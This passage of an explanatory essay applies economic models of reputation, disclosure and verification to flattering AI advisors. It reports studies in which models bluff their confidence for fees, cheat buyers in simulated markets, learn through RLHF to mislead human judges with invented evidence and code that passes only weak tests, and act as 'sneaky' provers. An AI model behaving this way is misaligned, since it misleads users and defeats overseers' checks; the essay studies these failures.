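Successes count for so little because a pleaser never misses one. Each praised plan that succeeds multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.9, and each one that fails multiplies them by 0.1. The user starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the advisor praises five plans in a row and all five succeed, the odds become

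1.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.89,

which is a 47% chance of honesty. A perfect record has made the user less confident, because an honest advisor would quite often have rejected one of those five plans by mistake.

The same record would support a different conclusion if pleasers praised half of all plans at random. Each praised plan that succeeded would then multiply the odds of honesty by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and five of them would raise the chance of honesty to 97%. So a user can't interpret a track record without knowing how a dishonest advisor would have behaved. The hardest case is a dishonest advisor that judges plans well and tells the truth as long as that benefits it.

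### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust an informant with unknown motives. The informant becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. An enemy can build credibility this way as well as a friend can, so an enemy has reason to be truthful until a decision is important enough that deceiving is worth losing the reputation.

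Suppose a dishonest advisor gains 1 from each future consultation as long as the user trusts it, and expects 20 more. Lying about today's plan would gain it *S*, but users discover one lie in four and then leave. A lie therefore loses the advisor 20/4 = 5 on average, so it tells the truth whenever *S* is below 5. On small questions, where *S* is below 5, its record is as good as an honest advisor's. A careful user who tests the advisor on small questions first will see only honest answers until the major decision, where *S* is above 5 and the advisor gains by lying.

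The prospect of future business keeps this advisor from telling any lie worth less than 5 to it. Sobel's theory uses this incentive to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The incentive weakens as the relationship nears its end, and with four consultations left, the advisor profits from any lie worth more than 1.

Governments face the same timing problem. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod modelled whether to use a double agent or a cracked code now, and risk exposing it, or save it for a more important occasion. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual result in models of advice, in which the advisor first builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it.

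Exploiting a reputation need not destroy it completely. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors with imperfect information, such as financial commentators. Because honest commentators are sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without them ever becoming certain of the dishonesty. In the running example, a single failure leaves a 13% chance that the advisor is honest. That chance would be zero if honest advisors never made mistakes.

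A subtler liar is much harder to catch. Suppose an advisor judges plans as well as an honest one and reports truthfully, except that it praises one in ten of the plans it thinks are bad. About 17% of the plans it praises will fail, compared with 10% for an honest advisor. A test that wrongly flags honest advisors 5% of the time and catches this liar 80% of the time needs roughly 125 praised plans with known results, and few people will start that many businesses.

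People sometimes give up a gain to protect their credibility. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, ran an experiment on joint ventures in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often stood to gain more from investment. Leaders preserved their credibility by holding back some investment recommendations that might have been profitable.

### When a good reputation rewards the expected answer

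So far the user has doubted the advisor's motives. An advisor may care more about appearing competent, which distorts advice in another way, even when every report is later checked. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to seem well informed. An evaluator hears the expert's report, later sees what happened, and revises their opinion of the expert's ability.

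In the simplest version, the expert says either "good" or "bad" and looks abler after being right. If the expert's private evidence is right with probability *a*, honest reporting is stable only when the plan's chance of being good, before anyone hears from the expert, lies between 1 − *a* and *a*. Suppose *a* is 70% and everyone already thinks a plan is 80% likely to be good. An expert whose evidence is unfavourable should then put the chance at

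(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

"Good" is still the more likely answer, so the expert says "good" and conceals the bad news. A user who requires 75% confidence would have dropped the plan if they had heard it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence is more finely graded, full honesty is impossible except in specially balanced cases, and experts can credibly convey only part of what they know. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction makes them look poorly informed. If experts know how able they are, and the evaluator expects them to state their considered opinion, they exaggerate instead, since abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

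In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that every report was truthful.

The incentive to agree is stronger when users judge an advisor before the results are known. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) starts from the fact that a rational person will think better of a source whose reports match what they already believe. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a plan is good, and thinks the advisor is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a fraud who guesses at random. The user should then expect an expert to criticise the plan 26% of the time and a fraud to criticise it 50% of the time. Criticism therefore lowers the user's estimate of the chance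 that the advisor is an expert from 50% to 34%, while praise raises it to 60%.

Gentzkow and Shapiro show that news organisations slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs for this reason, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an outlet that cares about its reputation for accuracy may withhold evidence it believes to be true. Independent evidence about what happened reduces the slant. If the user in the example learns that the plan was bad, the probability that the critic is an expert rises to 64%.

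Praise raises trust in this model but lowers it in the running example because the users suspect different things. A user who worries about flattery should trust an advisor less for praising a plan, even one that looks promising, while a user who worries only about competence should trust it more. This may partly explain why the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering model, since people who are sure they were right in a quarrel have some reason to credit an advisor that agrees.

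Concern for reputation can also ruin an honest expert's business. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a mechanic whose customers can't tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. The mechanic may be honest and want to do the right repair, or dishonest and always replace the engine. Customers can see the mechanic's past repairs but not whether the cars needed them, so every new engine makes the mechanic look worse. Customers stay away once their trust falls below a certain level, and the mechanic then has no chance to prove them wrong.

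If replacing one more engine would lower an honest mechanic's reputation to the level at which customers stop coming, the mechanic will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine. Customers foresee this and stay away sooner, which puts a mechanic with a slightly better reputation in the same position. The argument repeats, and a mechanic who cares enough about the future can lose almost all the benefit of being honest. In the running example, suppose users see an advisor's past verdicts but not the results, and stop asking once they think it is more likely than not to be a pleaser. Praising a single plan lowers their confidence that the advisor is honest from 60% to 43%. An honest advisor could keep its users only by criticising every plan, and then they would have no reason to ask.

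Morris's advisor faces a similar temptation, but his decision maker has to listen to the advice both times. Ely and Välimäki's customers can leave, and each comes only once. The loss is avoidable when customers also have long-term interests, because a returning customer gains from finding out whether the mechanic is honest. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) found in laboratory experiments that letting others see a player's past choices seldom did harm, and that its benefits were smaller than theory predicted.

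### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, combined doubts about an advisor's honesty and ability in one formal model, then gave the advisor's role to a language model. A user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which takes effort worth 0.5 and always succeeds, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds at 85% of the tasks that are easy for it and 15% of those that are hard. Only the agent observes which kind of task it has. It reports high or low confidence, and the user should delegate if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%.

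The agent has two hidden traits, ability and honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees over two rounds. The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid the evidence by talking her out of delegating.

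One observation can move the user's two beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose she starts at 50% for each trait, and strategic agents always report high confidence. With the paper's numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the user sees | Chance that the agent is honest | Chance that it is able |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| High confidence, then success | 46% | 75% |
| High confidence, then failure | 13% | 36% |
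| Low confidence | 100% | 20% |

Success makes the agent look more capable but slightly less honest, for the same reason as with the pleasers. Low confidence proves that the agent is honest but suggests that it can't do much.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would take high confidence to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee, and lose no trust when it failed, so it would face no penalty for lying.

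How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. The user in the table would stop delegating after one failure. An agent that bluffs on a hard task therefore gets today's fee for certain, but has only a 15% chance of succeeding and getting the next one. An agent that admits the task is hard gives up today's fee and secures the next. An agent will always bluff on hard tasks if it values today's fee more than 85% as much as the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, but it can't stop altogether, because the user would then no longer take failure as a sign of bluffing, and bluffing would carry no penalty.

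A strategic agent bluffs more often as its reputation for honesty and ability improves. Once the user's confidence is high enough to survive a failure, the agent bluffs every time, however patient it is. It may also do the opposite and conceal that a task is easy, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority.

The researchers ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the rules, its exact chance of success on each task, and what the user currently believed about it. They varied those beliefs and the weight on the current round across 100 settings and collected 3,999 valid answers. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, despite being told it would probably fail the hard ones.

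The advisor bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated its own credibility. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when she was certain to delegate. When, by its own estimates, one report would be more profitable than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

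These figures show that a model with exact information about its chances will misreport them when its objective rewards this, so better self-knowledge would not solve the problem. They don't show how often a model would bluff unprompted, because the instructions described the model as a strategic agent that should maximise its payoff, and the amount of bluffing changed with the wording.

The effect also appeared on real questions. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice maths questions, once outside the game and once within it. Outside the game, the model was already overconfident, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the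 game and 74% within it.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who believed the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the other 71% because a confident report on a hard task looks the same as one on an easy task. As in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the reports have no constant bias that the user could correct for.

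More capable agents would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. If every agent were strategic, the user who believed them would lose 562% of the possible gains when no agents were able, leaving her much worse off than if she had never used one, and 36% when all were able. She should avoid delegating unless at least 64% of agents are able. These calculations assume the two-round game and a simulated user, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any product.

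### A market where buyers can recognise sellers

Buyers have more chances to punish a dishonest seller when a market runs for more rounds. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran Dulleck and colleagues' market for 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both sellers and buyers. In some markets the sellers kept the same names, so buyers could remember how each seller had treated them. In others the names changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated other buyers.

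Standard theory predicts that reputation will make no difference. Everyone knows that round 16 is the last, so a selfish seller will cheat in it whatever its reputation. Sellers then have no reason to protect their reputations in round 15, or in round 14, and so on back to the start. In practice reputation did matter, but the direction of its effect depended on the sellers' instructions. The table shows the four buyers' total income over 16 rounds in markets without liability or verifiable treatments. Together they would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

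| Sellers' objective | Sellers not recognisable | Sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise their own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| None given | $103 | $184 |
| Maximise the combined payoff | about $405 | about $405 |

When selfish sellers were recognisable, buyers did far worse than if they had not gone to a seller. Selfish sellers intended to give the inadequate treatment to nearly everyone with a serious problem, whether or not buyers could recognise these sellers. Sellers with no stated objective cheated almost as much, though slightly less when they were recognisable.

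Reputation failed here even though buyers saw their own payoffs and could have avoided any seller who left their problem unsolved. Instead they chose mainly by price, and kept returning once prices were low enough. The objective in the sellers' instructions mattered much more than whether they had a record to protect. The study covers only one model, with 15 markets in each condition, and human buyers might be less forgiving. But in the human version of this market, reputation also attracted customers without making sellers much more honest.

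### Scoring stated probabilities

A record is more informative when the advisor states a probability instead of "good" or "bad", because a scoring rule can then reward accuracy exactly. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty at (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

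Suppose an advisor believes that a plan is 70% likely to succeed. If it says 70%, its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it says 90% to please the user, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

An advisor that assigns an event probability *p* but reports *r* adds (*r* − *p*)² to its expected penalty, so reporting *p* is always best if the advisor's only goal is a good score.

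Suppose an advisor trained for approval gains 1 if the user goes ahead with a plan, which requires a stated probability of success of at least 75%, and loses *k* times the scoring penalty. Raising a true 70% to 75% adds only 0.0025*k* to its expected loss. With *k* equal to 1, the advisor will claim 75% even for a plan that is certain to fail. With *k* equal to 16, it will still exaggerate for any plan whose chance of success it puts between 50% and 75%, and with *k* equal to 400, between 70% and 75%. A larger *k* narrows this range but never eliminates it. Arghal and colleagues note that scoring rules have this weakness when the forecaster has an interest in the decision, and another when the outcome depends on the decision. An advisor can also avoid being scored by talking users out of their plans.

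Calibration is a weaker test. An advisor is calibrated if plans it rates at 70% succeed 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number it uses. An advisor that says "50%" about every plan in the running example passes perfectly and is useless. The average penalty exposes it, because the penalty depends on two things: how far the stated probabilities are from the actual success rates, and how well they distinguish good plans from bad ones. With half of all plans good,

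average penalty = 0.25 + calibration error − discrimination.

| Advisor | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Ignorant, always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pleaser, always says 90% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |

The ignorant advisor in the table still has to know that half of all plans are good. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can pass a calibration test in the long run without knowing even that. If it rains only when the day's forecast chance of rain is below 50%, any fixed method of forecasting will fail the test. A forecaster who chooses partly at random can still pass, provided that the weather can't react to that day's random choice.

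The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and results. If it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 40% and too rarely on days with a forecast of 50%, the forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random, with odds that make the expected errors cancel out. Over time this keeps the forecasts calibrated whatever the weather, and the forecaster can make the remaining error arbitrarily small by spacing the possible forecasts more closely.

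An AI company that advertises good calibration has therefore shown little about its model's knowledge, and less about whether the model flatters users. The result also depends on which questions are scored. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence equally often to users' own plans and to answers about general knowledge. If the plans succeed 60% of the time and the answers are always right, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but overstates the plans' success rate by 20 points. Only a separate score for advice that users had a stake in would reveal this.

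### What is different about an AI model's record

One model gives advice to millions of people, so in principle its record is far larger than any human advisor's. It would take roughly 125 known results to expose the liar that praises one bad plan in ten, and a popular model could supply that many within hours if anyone collected them. No single user can collect them, because each sees only their own conversations, and the company has the conversations but usually doesn't know the results.

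Asking users to report results would introduce another bias. If people whose plans succeeded were three times as likely to report back as people whose plans failed, a pleaser's praise would appear right 75% of the time instead of 50%. An honest advisor's praise would appear right 96% of the time instead of 90%, so the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 21. A record compiled from tests avoids this problem, but it may not carry over to ordinary use if the model can recognise a test or predict which answers someone will check.

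Pooling also changes who has a reputation to protect. Sobel's informant tells the truth today in order to be believed tomorrow. A language model answering a question may not care whether it is believed later. The company does, but it can act on that only through how it trains and deploys the model. One flattering answer among millions barely affects the company's reputation, so the fear of exposure deters widespread flattery much more than it deters any single lie.

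Updates weaken the link between past and future advice. The people who had used GPT-4o before April 2025 had a record to go on, and it did not warn them about the version that OpenAI released that month under the same name. Suppose a user is 95% sure that the current version is honest, and that an update leaves a model's honesty unchanged with a probability of 80%. Otherwise, the new version is like a fresh draw from all advisors, 60% of which are honest. After the update, the user should be

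0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

sure. After a second update without new evidence, the figure is about 82%. Even a user who was completely certain about the old version could be only 92% sure of the next one.

A company could take advantage of this by earning trust with one version and then replacing it with a more flattering one, much as Sobel's enemy exploits the reputation it has built. A company could also release a more flattering version by accident, as OpenAI did. Fixed, dated versions would help, because each could have its own track record. Erlei and Meub, for example, were able to specify that they used gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 in their repeated markets. But a business can take years to succeed or fail, and by then the AI company may have retired the version that gave the advice.

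Much of the advice people want, such as how to answer an angry relative, never produces a result to score. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts the most slant in these cases, because users have no independent evidence and can judge the advisor only by whether it agrees with them. The only record that builds up is of user satisfaction, the same approval the advisor's training already rewarded.

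## Reasoning and evidence the user can check

Some advice never produces a result to score, but the advisor may still be able to show evidence for it. A user who can verify that evidence doesn't need to trust the advisor, because a genuine document proves the same thing whoever supplies it. But verifying the evidence doesn't reveal what was left out, and an advisor that aims to please would show the evidence for a plan and omit the evidence against it.

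### Why hiding bad news can fail

Milgrom (1981) argued in *Good News and Bad News* that, under certain conditions, salespeople gain nothing by keeping quiet, and credited Grossman with essentially the same argument. Economists call this unravelling.

Imagine an advisor has a market survey that scores the user's plan from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. The advisor wants the user to invest as much as possible, and the user will invest more if they expect a higher score. The advisor can show or withhold the survey, but can't forge it.

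If the user took silence to mean an average plan, they would expect a score of 3. An advisor with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by showing the survey. Once advisors show those scores, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an advisor with a 3 gains by showing it too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an advisor with a 2 also gains by showing it. Only a score of 1 stays hidden, so the user can infer it from silence.

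In Milgrom's model, a seller may know any number of facts about a product, and can be vague about them but can't lie. The seller could always disclose everything, so whatever it reports instead must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, and an estimate that is never too low can only be right on average if it is right every time. So when the seller says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes it only just meets it.

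If this worked for AI advice, the user would not need to know whether the advisor was honest. An advisor that only wanted to please would gain nothing by hiding a bad survey, because the user would already assume the worst.

However, people often don't assume the worst when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more lenient receivers withheld more.

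In the survey example, a user who takes silence to mean a score of 2.4 is fairly suspicious, since an average plan scores 3. But advisors with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent, so the true average when an advisor is silent is 1.5. Someone who played many rounds and saw the scores could learn this, but a user with one business plan doesn't get that practice.

### When the advisor may have no evidence

Even a perfectly sceptical user can't tell whether the advisor has reported everything if they don't know what evidence it holds. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption.

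Suppose the advisor has conclusive evidence about a plan with probability *h*, and otherwise has none. The plan has an even chance of being good, and a pleaser shows its evidence only when the evidence is favourable. After silence,

P(good | silence) = (1 − *h*) / (2 − *h*).

If the advisor always has evidence, silence proves that the plan is bad. If it has evidence 90% of the time, a plan it says nothing about has a 9% chance of being good. That chance rises to 33% if the advisor has evidence 50% of the time, and to 44% at 20%, so the user learns very little from silence. The pleaser can hide its bad news among the many cases where there was nothing to find. Users will also have some suspicion of an honest advisor that searched and found nothing, and it can't easily prove that it did.

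A company could narrow this gap by showing a complete log of the searches the model ran and the pages it opened. The user could then see what evidence the model had and whether it had looked for reasons the plan might fail.

Another difficulty is that few users will read all of a long log. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* facts when the seller has more. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. If a plan has ten aspects, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and the user has time for three, the best three scores will average about 82. A user who takes those scores as typical will badly overrate the plan, but one who reasons like Milgrom's buyer will expect the other seven to average about 36 and so estimate an average of 50 for the whole plan.

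That correction requires the user to know how many facts there are and that the advisor picked the best ones. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users had to guess whether the chatbot was selecting its facts, and they could still end up certain of something false.

### Choosing what to check

A user who can't check everything has to decide what to check, or let the advisor decide. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who hears a speaker's claims about two facts but can verify only one. In one example, the speaker is a consultant who wants a project to go ahead regardless of its merits.

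In the simplest version, each fact is a score between 0 and 1, every combination is equally likely, and the project is worth doing if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the consultant can check one score and accept the project if it is at least 1/2, but will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the consultant choose which score to prove and accepts only if it is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six. The threshold has to rise because the consultant will always choose the higher score. With a threshold of 1/2, the listener would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

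No rule can reduce the listener's probability of error below one in six here. Consider a good project with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, and two bad ones with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.6. A consultant with either bad project can make the same claims as a consultant with the good one. Whichever score the listener checks, one of the bad projects will pass. So the listener must either reject the good project or accept a bad one, and the error probabilities for the three projects add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein fit sets of three like this one into the range of possible scores without overlap, and the unavoidable errors add up to one in six.

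Letting the speaker choose which fact is checked works badly when neither fact means much without the other. A lawyer might claim that two witnesses contradict each other, while the judge has time to investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with every combination equally likely, a judge who always believed the lawyer would be wrong 10% of the time. The best rule that doesn't involve random choice would be wrong 9% of the time. The judge can reduce the error rate to 5% by asking the lawyer to state both accounts first and then investigating one witness at random.

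The same approach works for a list of citations. If an advisor has invented three of its ten sources and can steer the user to a genuine one, the user won't notice. Opening one source at random has a 30% chance of exposing an invention, and opening three has a 71% chance. The user needs the full list before choosing which to open, so that the advisor can't adjust its claims to suit the check.

### How checking habits can produce flattery

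Users may, however, accept answers that match their own views and check those that don't, rather than choosing which to check at random. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this habit alone can make flattery worthwhile, even for a company that gains nothing from agreement.

In their model, a user asks about an unknown number *θ*, such as next year's sales. The user's belief beforehand follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*₀, and the AI shares that starting point. The AI also receives a noisy signal *s* of the true number. An honest answer combines the two:

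*μ*₀ + *β*(*s* − *μ*₀).

The weight *β*, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's precision. The more precise the AI is, the more it follows its own evidence rather than what the user already thought.

The company has advertised a precision of *β*_H, perhaps based on results in mathematics, but the AI's precision on the user's topic is only *β*_L. The user doesn't know whether the AI is as precise on this topic as advertised, and judges this by how likely an AI with the advertised precision would be to give the answer. A check reveals *θ* exactly. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the AI is as precise as advertised. It decides in advance, perhaps through training, how the AI will turn its assessment into an answer, and the user knows this rule.

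Without any checks, the company's best rule is to exaggerate. Honest answers from a more precise AI vary more because they follow the evidence more closely. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the advertised AI has *β*_H = 0.97 and the actual AI has *β*_L = 0.3, so honest answers from the advertised AI would spread √(0.97/0.3) = 1.80 times as widely around the user's view. By multiplying each of the actual AI's departures from that view by 1.80, the company makes the two sets of answers identical.

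If users check every answer with the same probability *a*, the best multiplier *k* solves

1/*k* − (*β*_L/*β*_H)*k* = [*aβ*_L/(1 − *β*_H)](*k* − 1).

The left side is what the company gains by stretching the answers slightly further. The right side is what it loses because checks will find them further from the truth. For an honest AI, *k* is 1, so the right side is zero while the left side is positive. A little exaggeration therefore always benefits the company. If a user expects to sell 50 units a month and the AI's own estimate is 60, the results are:

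| Share of answers users check | Multiplier *k* | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 68 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 62 |
| All | 1.06 | 61 |

Checking surprising answers more often can reverse the distortion. A check hurts the company even when the answer was honest, because a less precise AI tends to give answers further from the truth. With the values above, one check of an honest answer lowers the log odds that the AI is as good as advertised by 9.6 on average, equivalent to dividing the odds by about 15,000. This gives the company a strong reason to avoid checks, which it can do by moving answers towards what the user already believes. For a small move, the company gains more from fewer checks than it loses from the added error. If this gain also outweighs the advantage of looking bold, the AI becomes sycophantic.

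Cheng and Reshidi calculated the best rule for users who almost never check an answer that matches their view and check up to a quarter of surprising ones. The AI then shifts its answer towards the user's view in about 85% of cases. It still exaggerates when its assessment is very far from the user's view, because the chance of a check has levelled off there and moving the answer slightly closer to that view would not reduce it.

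This reason for agreeing with the user differs from the one in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where a source that names one of two outcomes agrees with its audience to look well informed. When the answer is an estimate, staying close to the user's view is a sign of poor information, so the company needs another reason to do it.

The theory also predicts that flattery will vary by topic. For a given advertised precision, flattery should disappear both where the AI is nearly as precise as advertised and where it knows almost nothing and has to exaggerate to look informed. Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that models give in to a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits the theory, but there could be a simpler explanation, such as graders being worse at judging law.

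Cheng and Reshidi conclude that no pattern of checking makes the AI honest. Some patterns are still much better than others. In their example, checking everything leaves an exaggeration of only 6%. A user can sensibly decide what to check before reading the answer, or toss a coin, so that welcome answers get the same scrutiny as unwelcome ones. One user who does this will catch flattery that others miss, but won't change how a company trains its model, since that depends on what users do as a whole.

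Cheng and Reshidi show that it is rational to check surprising answers more if the stakes rise fast enough with the surprise, for instance because a surprising answer would lead the user to abandon a safe course. But for someone hoping to start a business, the welcome answer often carries the higher stakes, because it leads them to spend their savings.

The argument is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the company knows how weak its model is on each topic and can train it to follow an exact rule. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that companies don't always know their models that well. Even so, the incentive could affect a model without anyone planning it, if training rewards answers that graders accept and graders check surprising answers most closely.

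Making checks easier doesn't necessarily help either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many receivers, each of whom can make an effort to verify the message. When verification becomes easier, receivers scrutinize strong claims more, and the sender's best response is to make its message less informative.

### From machine-checked proofs to judgement

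How much a check can achieve depends on what the AI has produced.

| Output | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the user's question |
| Tested code | That the program works in the cases tested | Whether it works in other cases |
| Claim with a cited source | That the source exists and supports the claim | What other sources say |
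| Judgement | Whether the stated reasons are true | Whether they justify the verdict |

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step, so a pleaser can't get a false theorem past it by writing persuasively. Praise for a plan is harder to check, because a pleaser can support it using only true reasons. Most advice mixes parts that vary in how easily the user can check them. In a business plan, the user can recalculate the cash flow and look up the rent, but the conclusion that enough customers will come is still a judgement.

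A check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the running example, 70 of every 100 consultations end in praise, 47 of them for good plans and 23 for bad ones. If a check exposes a fraction *c* of the 23 and never rejects a good plan, then

P(good | praise that passes) = 47 / [47 + 23(1 − *c*)].

A user who requires 75% confidence can rely on praise that passes a check if the check exposes about a third of the bad plans. A check that exposes half of them raises the user's confidence to 80%. But an advisor trained for approval may learn to produce errors that the check misses, which would lower the share of bad plans it exposes.

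### When training defeats the check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge the models' responses to 250 questions from each task. The judges had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and they earned more for judging correctly. They could read the passage or run the program on tests of their own.

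The researchers tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one derived from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
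| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, judges choosing between two possible answers ended up less accurate than chance. If a user checked a praised plan, missed errors at the rates in that row, and never rejected a good plan, praise that passed the check would be 83% likely to be right before training and 76% likely after it.

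The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with subtle errors of reasoning. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write flawed programs that passed every test the judges thought of. If someone always runs the same few tests, training can easily teach a model to make errors that those tests miss, which is another reason to vary checks at random.

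Later work shows that the problem is more general. Cheng and Reshidi cite experiments published in 2025 in which models trained on users' reactions learned to game that feedback. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that better training methods may not help if a model can predict its evaluators' mistakes. Neither result shows how often a current commercial model misleads people this way.

### Training models to be easy to check

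Developers can also train a model to produce work whose errors are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

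The researchers then set up a game in which a large model, the prover, wrote solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in some rounds (its "helpful" role) and of wrong solutions in others (its "sneaky" role). The researchers alternated between training the verifier on both kinds of solution and training the prover to convince the improved verifier.

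Kirchner and colleagues wanted the helpful prover to produce correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and they wanted no prover of the same kind to be able to get a wrong solution accepted. Together, these conditions amount to a separating equilibrium between honest and dishonest provers. In practice, the researchers aimed only to approximate this.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although no human had taken part in the training. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier had a tenth of that. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

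The prover's easily checked solutions were correct for about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. A developer competing on accuracy would be reluctant to accept it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by using two models. The solver was trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrote the solution in a form that a verifier could check, and was rewarded only if it kept the solver's answer. In tests, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the earlier way. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the earlier method may have done badly partly because their version of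 it gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution.

Both methods need problems with known answers to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones during training. Developers have many such problems in mathematics and programming, but few about business plans and none about how to answer an angry relative.

### Whether the reasoning shows what drove the answer

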